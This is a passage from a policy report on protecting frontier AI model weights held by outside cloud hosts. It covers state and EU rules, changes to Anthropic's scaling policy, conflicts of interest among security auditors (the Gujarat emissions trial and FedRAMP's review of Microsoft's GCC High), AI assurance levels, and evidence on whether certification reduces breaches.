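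Illinois's SB 315 is stricter because it provides for annual independent audits from 2028. How useful these audits are for hosted models will depend on how closely the auditor examines the host that holds the weights. An auditor who only checks whether the developer follows its published framework could stop after reading the hosting contract and the host's SOC 2 report. Auditing the rented data hall as part of the developer's security would require access that the developer may not be able to grant.

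Two California bills deal with auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits over injury or damage. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and created a way to report their misconduct. Such rules might make an audit more trustworthy, but neither bill would have required a host to give auditors access.

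On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court could enforce it. The signatories include Google, which hosts Anthropic, and xAI, whose parent SpaceX also does, but not Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave. Even Google could comply with the accord by auditing its own AI development without including its cloud tenants.

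| Rule | Whom it binds | Outside check | Reach to a separate host |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers; the code binds only those that sign | Some outside security reviews; the Commission can demand information | Through the developer |
| EU NIS2 directive | Cloud and data-centre companies, among others | Audits if a national authority orders them | Direct |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, chiefly large ones | None required | Through the developer |
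| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | None required | Through the developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Through the developer |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | External auditor | None, unless the host signed and includes its tenants |

### Anthropic's promise about partners' environments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once dealt with hosted models more explicitly than any of these American laws. The October 2024 version set a security standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for models with certain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Anthropic had to show that it was highly protected against most attackers trying to steal model weights, including criminal groups and corporate espionage teams.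 It also promised to document how every relevant model would meet the standard, even in a partner's environment with different safeguards.

Anthropic backed the promise by undertaking to restrict deployment and further training if it could not show that it met the standard. In principle, it could therefore have lost the use of a host's machines if that host was insecure. The policy also called for plans to audit Anthropic's security, including attacks by independent experts and tests on samples of its controls. It did not specify whether the auditors would visit partners, or whether anyone outside the company would see the documentation on partners.

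Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept the promise word for word but narrowed the list of attackers by excluding "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that a would-be weapon maker was more likely to get help by tricking a public model into answering than by stealing one.

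That same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) fulfils the promise on partners' security in one row of a table. Partners must have equivalent controls, including multi-factor authentication, code review by more than one person, separation between systems, protection against insiders, activity logs and penetration tests. The requirements are sensible, but the report does not identify the partners or explain how Anthropic checks their compliance.

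The report's account of physical attacks also concentrates on Anthropic's own premises, covering break-ins at offices, stolen devices and coerced employees, but not an intruder in a host's data hall. Attacks on cloud providers appear separately, as a supply-chain risk. One of the main new measures was a limit on data leaving the systems that hold the weights, similar to the one RAND recommends. Anthropic's list of controls that partners must have does not include this limit, though the list gives only examples.

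### Who counts as an insider?

Anthropic had promised to protect its model weights against corporate espionage teams. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought this had to include teams at the companies that host its models, and argued that Anthropic was probably not keeping the promise. Google, Amazon and Microsoft run Claude on their own machines, and an espionage team at one of them with a senior executive's backing would have almost unlimited physical access to those machines.

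Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, replied that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He later added that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with Habryka's concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, took "insider" to include people at partner companies with authorised access. He considered theft by a host's executives outside the policy's scope because, for models of that capability, he worried mainly about individuals and small terrorist groups.

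The dispute was over the word "insider", which the policy had not clearly defined. Habryka thought it naturally meant Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the exclusion would then cover 50 to 100 people, compared with 2,000 or 3,000 if it also included the hosts' staff. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights. But the policy referred to access to *systems that process* weights, and Karnofsky was unsure why it used that wording.

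Habryka's reading is the more natural one, since the policy lists "internal employees" among the attackers and deals with partners separately. He thought theft by a host was unlikely, with about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The ambiguity about "access" matters more for a host's ordinary staff. If the word meant authorised access to the weights, the ASL-3 standard covered a bribed technician who could open a server but had no permission to read them. If access to the machine was enough, the standard excluded that technician. Anthropic could hardly tell a host which of its workers to guard against until it had settled which meaning applied.

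### The current version

Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify the point. Instead, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and dropped the detailed criteria. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still the latest on Anthropic's website in mid-November, contains no promise about partners' environments.

| Version | Partners' environments | Insiders outside the standard |
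|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Document how models there will meet the standard | Highly sophisticated ones working for a state |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Same promise | Also anyone with lasting or requestable access to systems that process weights |
| 3.4, July 2026 | No specific promise | No definition; Anthropic will keep protections at least as robust as ASL-3 |

Dropping the promise does not show that Anthropic has relaxed its demands on hosts. Anthropic says specific measures may change but the protections will stay as strong or become stronger, which should include the controls it required of partners in 2025. It also publishes a separate framework to comply with SB 53, and says this framework covers the protection of weights. But outsiders can no longer cite a promise in the main policy when they ask for the documentation.

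Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, conclude that Anthropic kept its existing protections but weakened its commitments for the future. Version 2.2 required security against state-level thieves for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. In the new policy, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for the whole industry but does not promise to follow that recommendation alone. It reasons that a cautious developer might fall behind reckless ones and lose its influence.

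The recommendations also treat rival hosts more leniently. For models that could help make known kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic asks for a strong argument that theft would not make individuals or fairly small teams much more dangerous. That standard fits Karnofsky's view of the threat but does not cover executives at a host. For models that automate research, Anthropic suggests that companies bound by a credible safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. Google could then compete with Anthropic and host its models without counting as a threat to the weights. This may be reasonable for Google as a company, but a safety regime for Google's models would not stop a Google technician from taking a bribe.

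Outside checks are limited. Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review does not cover whether the protections work. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. It must get an external review of a report only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

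Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer still reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. This review would be a good time to insist on audit rights and secure sites, since the host has not yet signed. But the officer no longer has a specific standard for partners to check the contract against.

### Amazon, OpenAI and Google

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counts twelve developers with such policies. How much a policy must require of an outside host depends on whether the developer owns its data centres.

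Amazon both develops frontier models and hosts those of other companies. Its Frontier Model Safety Framework of February 2025 relies on AWS's own defences, including the Nitro system, to protect the models Amazon develops. If Amazon wants more guards around those models, it can order its own data-centre staff to provide them. Anthropic's Claude also runs on AWS, but as a customer's model, and the framework gives Anthropic no right to the same treatment. Amazon may well protect both equally. It could remove the doubt by promising tenants at least the level of security it gives its own models of similar capability.

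OpenAI depends heavily on hosts, so it has more reason than Amazon to write rules for them. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework calls for regular third-party audits of security controls for models it rates "High" in dangerous capability. The framework is firmer on outside audits than Anthropic's current policy, but it does not single out hosted models as Anthropic's policy once did, so an audit of OpenAI's own network and staff might satisfy it.

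The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matches dangerous capabilities to security levels based on RAND's, up to roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Google presents these levels as recommendations for all developers, much as Anthropic now does. Google runs most of its models in its own data centres, so it rarely has to persuade another company to adopt them. But it lets some customers run Gemini on their own premises, where the customer is the host.

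### Passing the duty on by contract

Lawmakers have a good argument for regulating only the developer. The developer knows what its model can do, how much damage a theft would cause and which safeguards its work can tolerate. If it is liable for poor security wherever the weights are, it will demand adequate protection from each host and pay for it. Regulators then do not need to write separate rules for a bare-metal cloud and a landlord who provides only power and cooling. A host that improves its security for one careful tenant might also improve it for the others.

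A developer that faces serious penalties can also use them in negotiations, by telling the host that the law bars the developer from placing a model in a data hall it cannot inspect. Banks make this argument to their suppliers under DORA, which requires particular audit rights in the contract. Any host that wants a bank's business for a critical function has to accept those rights, so no bank loses access to a supplier by asking for more than its competitors do.

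The AI laws give developers a much weaker version of this argument, because they prescribe no terms for hosting contracts. A host can reply that other developers signed without an inspection clause and that many of them want the same chips. Refusing to sign would leave the developer short of computing power now, while signing without the clause might lead to a penalty later. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic will pay Volta for five hours of service. The EU's maximum gives developers a stronger argument, since 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue.

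A developer that wants to comply may be unable to, because the host can refuse an inspection or stricter security measures. If a regulator later found the host's security inadequate, it could fine the developer but might have no power under the AI law to make the host fix it. A developer bound by a long contract could not easily move its model.

Legislators could fix much of this by copying DORA's method. An AI law could forbid developers to place frontier weights with a host unless the contract gives the developer and its regulator rights to inspect, prompt notice of incidents, and the same rights against the host's landlords and other subcontractors. Developers with little bargaining power would gain the most, because a host that refused these terms would lose the business of every developer the law covers.

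### Giving the host duties of its own

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues, argues for regulating the host directly. It compares compute providers, which rent out large amounts of computing power, to banks that help enforce laws against money laundering. Frontier models need so many chips that few companies can supply them, so regulators would have few companies to oversee. The paper proposes four roles for the provider: securing AI systems and infrastructure, keeping records of customers' use, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules against those who break them.

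A host can do some of the record-keeping without reading a customer's data. Take the earlier example of 4,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and suppose that they are Nvidia B200s. Each chip can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and a training run might achieve 40% of that:

32,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

At that rate, the customer would reach SB 53's threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁶ operations, in about 40 days. The host knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, so it could tell a regulator that the customer might have trained such a model. It could not be sure, because the customer might have used the chips to serve an existing model or run many small experiments.

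In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that US clouds verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who might train a powerful model and to be able to shut down those customers' computing promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Both proposals focused on wrongdoing by customers and would have done little to stop a host's own technician from stealing a developer's weights.

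For that developer, securing the infrastructure is the most valuable of the four roles. A law could require any host that accepts frontier weights to meet a stated security level, have an independent assessor test the site, and give the results to its tenants. The host would owe these duties even to a developer that lacks the bargaining power to negotiate for them. The law could also apply directly to landlords.

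The monitoring roles are harder to defend. A host that must verify what its customers do may want to inspect their work, but hardware attestation and TEEs exist largely to prevent that. Recording only how many chips customers use, and for how long, avoids this conflict but reveals less. Many hosts also compete with their tenants, so if the law requires reports, the host should send them to the regulator and withhold them from its own AI researchers.

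A customer could also evade the rules by moving a training run to a country without them or by splitting it between several clouds, though splitting it would be slow and awkward. A developer that owns its data centres would have no outside host to report on it, so Google and Meta would face less scrutiny than smaller rivals that rent, unless the law treated their internal data-centre businesses as hosts too.

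A host with enforcement powers could halt a competitor's service by mistake or for its own benefit. A law meant to get hosts to intervene would also have to override contracts that restrict suspension, like CoreWeave's with OpenAI, and protect hosts that acted in good faith. It could limit hosts to brief emergency cut-offs and leave longer ones to a regulator or court.

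## Auditor independence and depth of access

Hosting contracts, attestations and several of the newer laws rely on an auditor to examine the host, and the host usually hires that auditor. Critics argue that an auditor who wants to keep the client has a motive to be lenient, because the host pays the fee and can hire a different firm next year. They add that the host decides which records, rooms and employees the auditor sees, and they conclude that audit reports will tend to be too favorable to the host.

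### How well the argument fits cloud hosts

Hosts choose their own auditors for SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, and they hire their own assessors when they apply to FedRAMP. The main exceptions are audits that a government authority orders and audits that customers arrange themselves. Letting the developer choose the auditor would help, but the people whom a stolen model might harm would still have no say, and a developer that is short of chips may want a clean report almost as much as the host does, because a bad one could delay its next model.

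When a host pays for its own audit, the accounting firm is under pressure to be lenient because it wants next year's fee and hopes to sell the host other work. The payment itself is a weaker objection, since somebody has to pay and an accountant who gets the same fee for any opinion gains nothing this year by being lenient.

Replacing an auditor takes the host some time and money because the new firm has to learn its systems. Customers will also see a new signature, but only if they compare the latest report with an earlier one.

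The host's control over access is the most serious problem for security audits. A financial auditor can ask a client's bank to confirm a balance, but a data centre auditor has few outsiders to ask, because the host keeps the door logs, network diagrams and server list. If the host withholds too much, the auditor can qualify its opinion or decline to give one, but only if it realises that something is missing. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee who had allegedly hidden a cloud platform's deficiencies from its assessors. ProPublica reports that she also allegedly told others to conceal the system's true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which faces no charges, says it brought the matter to the government.

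A simple inequality describes when leniency pays. Let *V* be the value of the client's future business to the auditor, and *r* the extra chance of losing that business if the auditor reports a serious fault. Let *L* be the auditor's loss if someone exposes a false report, and *d* the chance of exposure. A purely self-interested auditor will report honestly if

*d* × *L* > *r* × *V*

Suppose that *V* is $2 million and *r* is 30%, so that honesty costs the auditor $600,000 on average. A large firm with $50 million to lose then has a financial reason to be honest if the chance of exposure is above 1.2%. For a small firm with $5 million to lose, the threshold is 12%. These numbers are made up, and many accountants would be honest anyway, but the inequality helps compare reforms because each changes one or more of its terms.

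### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, where many industrial plants must hire a private firm each year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Plants chose and paid their auditors, although the rules already looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify a firm for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. At the price plants paid, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

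The trial covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions during 2009 and 2010. The researchers put 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors by accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

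Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements found 59% of plants above it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just under the limit.

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | In auditors' reports | In repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

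Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant met the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from picking better firms.

Average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants under the new system, mostly because the dirtiest plants released cleaner waste water. However, the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

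### From factory chimneys to data centres

The trial is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, but it can't show how often security auditors mislead their readers. A large accounting firm has much more to lose than a small pollution auditor who sells reports below cost, so the trial is not grounds for assuming that 29% of the results in SOC 2 reports are false. The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They also tested the changes as a package, so they cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

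Security is also harder to measure than pollution. A second team can sample the same chimney ten days later and compare the numbers. A second auditor can likewise recheck some security controls, such as whether former employees' accounts still work, but no instrument can measure whether a supervisor would have noticed a bribed technician.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative: whoever relies on the auditor secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. This could work well in a data centre. A developer could arrange with one senior manager at the host to create an account for a fictitious former employee, or to hide a harmless device in one of the developer's own racks. If the auditor missed either, the developer would learn that the audit can overlook such problems, which the audit report could not have shown.

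The effect on emissions may be the hardest to reproduce, because it depended on a regulator that acted on the audit reports. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants at least once. A host with a qualified opinion faces awkward questions from its customers, but they may need its chips too badly to leave. More honest audits might reveal weaknesses that hosts don't fix, unless the hosting contract penalizes a bad result.

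### Microsoft's GCC High

Even an honest auditor with good incentives needs enough access to assess the system. US government reviewers spent more than four years trying to get that access to GCC High, a suite of Microsoft's Office 365 services for sensitive government data. ProPublica reconstructed the dispute from internal FedRAMP documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

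The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after an outside assessor paid by Microsoft had examined it. FedRAMP started its own review that April. Its reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where Microsoft encrypted and decrypted it. Microsoft said drawing these for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with the email service, Exchange Online. After some months, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where along the route it encrypted the data. One reviewer said the discussion never got past Exchange.

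Microsoft had hired two assessment firms, first Coalfire and then Kratos. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 both firms privately admitted they could hardly get the information needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns in confidence, because it knew they might leave them out of a report for a paying client. The private channel is good evidence that FedRAMP took the conflict of interest seriously, but it is a poor remedy, because an agency that reads only the official report won't learn of the concerns.

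Kratos stands by its assessment. It says Microsoft supplied all the diagrams that FedRAMP's rules required, and it "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder, and it placed Kratos on a corrective action plan that could have led to the loss of its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

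In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director told Microsoft that the review was over and that it would have to start again. The Justice Department's chief information officer took Microsoft's side at a meeting that December. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says the hiring was unrelated to her decisions on GCC High. A new FedRAMP director reopened the review in 2024 with a new team. The team finished reviewing only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found basic problems with how Microsoft looked for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. It reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

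FedRAMP nevertheless authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024. The rules had let agencies use it during the review, and several already relied on it. The team concluded that a refusal would disrupt their work, and preferred to authorize it with conditions and a cover report that warned agencies of unknown risks.

Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation", fixed problems where it could, and has met the conditions. It also says FedRAMP never sent it the team's harsh conclusion. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, blamed the missing diagrams on the lack of any standard for drawing them, and argued that a regulator should accept the answers of the assessors it accredits. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High. It defended the programme in general, saying that it had strengthened oversight and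 that FedRAMP's job is to check that agencies have enough information, not to decide whether a service is secure enough.

Microsoft has a fair point about the lack of a standard, but the reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail. Two people who had helped build Microsoft's government cloud also said that even its own engineers struggled to map its products. If they are right, part of the problem was that Microsoft had no clear picture to share, and an auditor could not get one regardless of who paid the fee.

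The case shows how people can set aside an audit's findings when they already depend on the service being audited. A developer that moves its weights into a new data hall before anyone has inspected it is in the same position as those agencies, because acting on a bad result would then mean interrupting its own service. The case doesn't prove that GCC High was insecure, and ProPublica does not link any theft to the missing diagrams.

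Microsoft's written security plan for GCC High also did not mention that engineers in China helped maintain the service, the arrangement behind the "digital escorts" described earlier. Microsoft says it told Justice Department officials about the arrangement before 2020. An assessor who worked from the written plan would have had no reason to ask about it.

### The allegations against Delve

Software companies now help clients collect audit evidence and may also introduce them to an auditor. In 2026, anonymous posts on Substack accused one such startup, Delve, of fraud. The startup accelerator Y Combinator then quietly dropped the company, which had reached a $300 million valuation, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, citing an article in *Inc.* magazine, describes claims that Delve produced fraudulent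 audit reports and fabricated evidence of security controls for hundreds of customers.

Delve disputes the accusations. According to The American Bazaar, the company says that it does not issue compliance reports and that customers can use their own auditor or one from its network of independent firms. Delve also says the allegedly fake evidence was templates. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the claims, and according to Mondaq, such conduct is probably not the norm.

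Drafting a security policy from a template is normal. It matters more whether the auditor also checked records from the client's own systems, such as a log of who entered the building. A large cloud is unlikely to rely on a start-up for its attestation, but one of its smaller suppliers might. A developer reading that supplier's report should ask who introduced the auditor and whether the auditor has given dozens of other companies nearly identical results.

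### Licences, peer review, reputation and liability

In the United States, only a licensed accounting firm may sign a SOC 2 opinion, and a state board can revoke its licence. A firm therefore has much to lose if it is caught issuing a false report, but boards rely heavily on complaints, and a customer who receives a false report seldom has grounds to suspect it. Gujarat's auditors also held certificates that the regulator could withdraw.

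American accounting firms that perform these examinations also normally undergo peer review, in which another firm examines a selection of their work every three years. This should catch an auditor who signed an opinion without doing the tests. It is less likely to catch a host that edited its door log, because the reviewer reads the auditor's files and does not visit the data centre. The reviewer also usually has the same conflict of interest as the auditor, because the firm under review chooses and pays it.

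An auditor may profit from a reputation for strictness if customers look for its name, or for leniency if hosts do. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence in related work that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat. They expect reputation to matter more in a market with a few large firms, but note that concentration has not kept American reporting reliable without a regulator. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, had a great deal to lose, but that did not keep its audits of Enron reliable, and it collapsed in 2002 after Enron failed.

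Liability gives a developer limited protection. The developer has no contract with the host's auditor, so it would often struggle to sue over a careless opinion, and an auditor can defend an honest mistake by saying it promised only reasonable assurance. The government has stronger tools. In 2021, the Justice Department said it would use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, to pursue contractors that knowingly misrepresent their security. But this approach mainly covers services sold to the government, rather than private hosting deals such as one between CoreWeave and OpenAI.

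### Random assignment, a common fund and inspection

Random assignment would bring *r* in the inequality close to zero, because an auditor could not keep a client by pleasing it. It is harder to arrange for clouds than for textile plants, because few firms can audit a very large data centre and some of them also sell consulting to its owner. A new auditor may also need months to understand the systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time where learning takes a lot of time or effort.

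A developer and a host could adopt a version of this by contract without waiting for a law. They could agree on five qualified firms, choose one by lot to serve for three years, fix its fee in advance and give up the right to dismiss it for an unwelcome finding. The auditor might still want to please both companies to stay on the next list, but it would have much less reason to fear the host alone.

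If a common fund paid for audits, auditors would not be paid directly by the hosts they audit. For example, a yearly levy of $1,000 per megawatt would raise $1.7 million from the 1.7 gigawatts that CoreWeave had in use in September 2026, which should pay for at least one thorough audit. The fund should pay enough to cover the real cost of the work, because underpaid auditors will save money by testing less, as they apparently did in Gujarat. Central payment would also achieve little if hosts could still choose the most lenient auditor.

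The third reform is to inspect the auditors. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work, investigates failures and imposes fines. The PCAOB does not oversee SOC 2 examinations, even when the firm performing them also audits the host's financial accounts.

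The PCAOB model raises the chance of exposure, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted the law to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not include this. Suppose a similar body for cloud security repeated 20% of audits, and each repeat had an even chance of catching a false finding. The chance of exposure would be 10%, easily enough to deter the large firm in the earlier example but not quite enough to deter the small one.

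Such a body would also need enough staff. FedRAMP exercised a mild form of this oversight when it acted against Kratos, but ProPublica found that the programme now has a yearly budget of $10 million and roughly two dozen employees, who focus on issuing authorizations quickly.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors" for AI. This non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between audit and industry jobs. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

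Their paper also sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in an audit. Higher levels involve more access for the auditor, who may need internal details of the model, training records, information on how the company uses its computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

Brundage and colleagues wrote the levels for audits of AI developers. The last column of the table lists what each level might require at a host.

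| Level | What the audit relies on | Possible access at a host |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company; conclusions mainly about one system | Documents, selected records and interviews for the service that the developer rents |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less trust in the company's statements; a view of the whole organisation | Complete logs taken directly from the door and network systems; staff whom the auditor picks; landlords' sites |
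| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than AAL-2 | Unannounced visits, hidden test faults and the auditor's own measurements of firmware |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out deception that would materially affect the result | Independent proof that the host has disclosed every relevant server, connection and copy of the weights |

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, and say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain business from these recommendations, but that is no reason to dismiss the distinction between the levels.

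A typical SOC 2 examination of a host would probably fall near AAL-1, because the host supplies most of the evidence. AAL-2 would be a large improvement and needs no new technology. An auditor with the full door log could choose its own sample and compare the entries with the camera footage and the staff rota. The FedRAMP review of GCC High would have fallen short of AAL-2, because the reviewers never got all the information they had asked for.

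AAL-4 would be extremely hard to reach at a host, because the auditor would have to prove that no hidden copy of the weights exists. Hardware attestation cannot reveal a copy on a second server behind a wall. A host could reduce the doubt by letting the auditor trace every cable and compare the building's power use with its list of machines, but a copy on a small drive would use no noticeable power.

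Hosts' objections that an audit could expose other tenants' secrets, or that audit notes could leak, are stronger when the auditor sees this much. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. In a shared data centre, the host could also remove other tenants' names from the logs, as long as the auditor could check that it had removed nothing else.

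Brundage and colleagues also want each audit conclusion to state the conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. An audit opinion on a cloud host might cover named buildings, landlords and server types, with a new review after any serious incident. No valid opinion would then cover the newly leased building in the earlier example until an auditor had visited it.

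## Evidence on whether assurance reduces breaches

Developers that buy audits or negotiate audit rights hope to make theft or sabotage of their models less likely. Showing that assurance works for frontier AI requires evidence that organisations with outside assurance suffer fewer breaches, that the assurance causes the difference, and that the effect holds against skilled attackers who want model weights. The evidence is weaker for the second claim than for the first, and weakest for the third.

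Very little of the evidence concerns the two documents that a host is most likely to offer, a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. There seems to be no well-established estimate of how much either reduces breaches. Schoenfeld (2024), in *Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits*, describes the study as one of the first systematic analyses of SOC audits, although the AICPA had introduced them more than a decade earlier. Schoenfeld also notes that recent surveys of audit research deal almost exclusively with audits of financial statements and do not recognise SOC audits.

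Some research on ISO/IEC 27001 measures how investors react to certification. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 certification announcements and found that the companies' share prices performed better than market movements would predict. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) found the opposite in an international sample. Even if the two agreed, they would show only what investors expected, and investors know little about a company's physical and firmware security.

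### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

The most striking figures come from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme based on five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, malware protection, and timely software updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body reviews its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an outside assessor also tests a sample of its systems.

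Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the UK government commissioned, cites 2022 data showing that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, the UK cyber security minister put the reduction at 92% and said the government could now prove the scheme's effectiveness. In a 2026 press release, the government repeated the 92% figure and added "proving it works".

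Comparing organisations that hold the same policy removes differences in what the insurer covers, but claims don't capture every breach, because a company that never notices a theft won't claim for it. Small British organisations that get the certificate can receive free insurance of up to £25,000. Pye Tait Consulting interviewed some that already had larger policies elsewhere, and these would probably claim on the larger policy instead. An uncertified organisation has to buy cover, and may do so because it expects trouble.

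Organisations that choose certification are also unusual. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, under 1%, held a certificate in early 2024. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey of 606 current and former certificate holders, most thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the five controls anyway. The consultants suggest that these organisations may be more inclined to take security seriously, or may be overconfident. They also surveyed 516 organisations that had never held the certificate and found them similarly confident in their own security, so self-assessment is weak evidence of which organisations are safer.

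There is better evidence that the five controls work. The evaluation cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, who found that the controls mitigated 99% of the internet-originating vulnerabilities they examined. However, a company can install updates and configure a firewall without obtaining a certificate, and a certificate for a different standard does not ensure that it has done so. Of 53 surveyed organisations with ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five controls. The sample is small, but a developer should not assume that a host has all five controls in place because it holds ISO/IEC 27001, even though that certificate sounds more demanding.

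HITRUST, an American organisation that runs its own security certification scheme, has publicised yearly breach rates below 1% for the computing environments it certifies. These rates are encouraging, but HITRUST has a commercial interest in them and relies on its customers to report their breaches. The rates also cover only the certified environments, not whole companies, and are hard to interpret without the rate for similar uncertified environments. HITRUST's warning about reports that do not cover the service the customer uses is more useful to a developer.

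### Adverse selection in trust seals

Certified organisations can also be worse than average. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined the seals that websites display to reassure visitors. It compared the membership lists of two certifiers, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, with safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a test machine to look for spyware.

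| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

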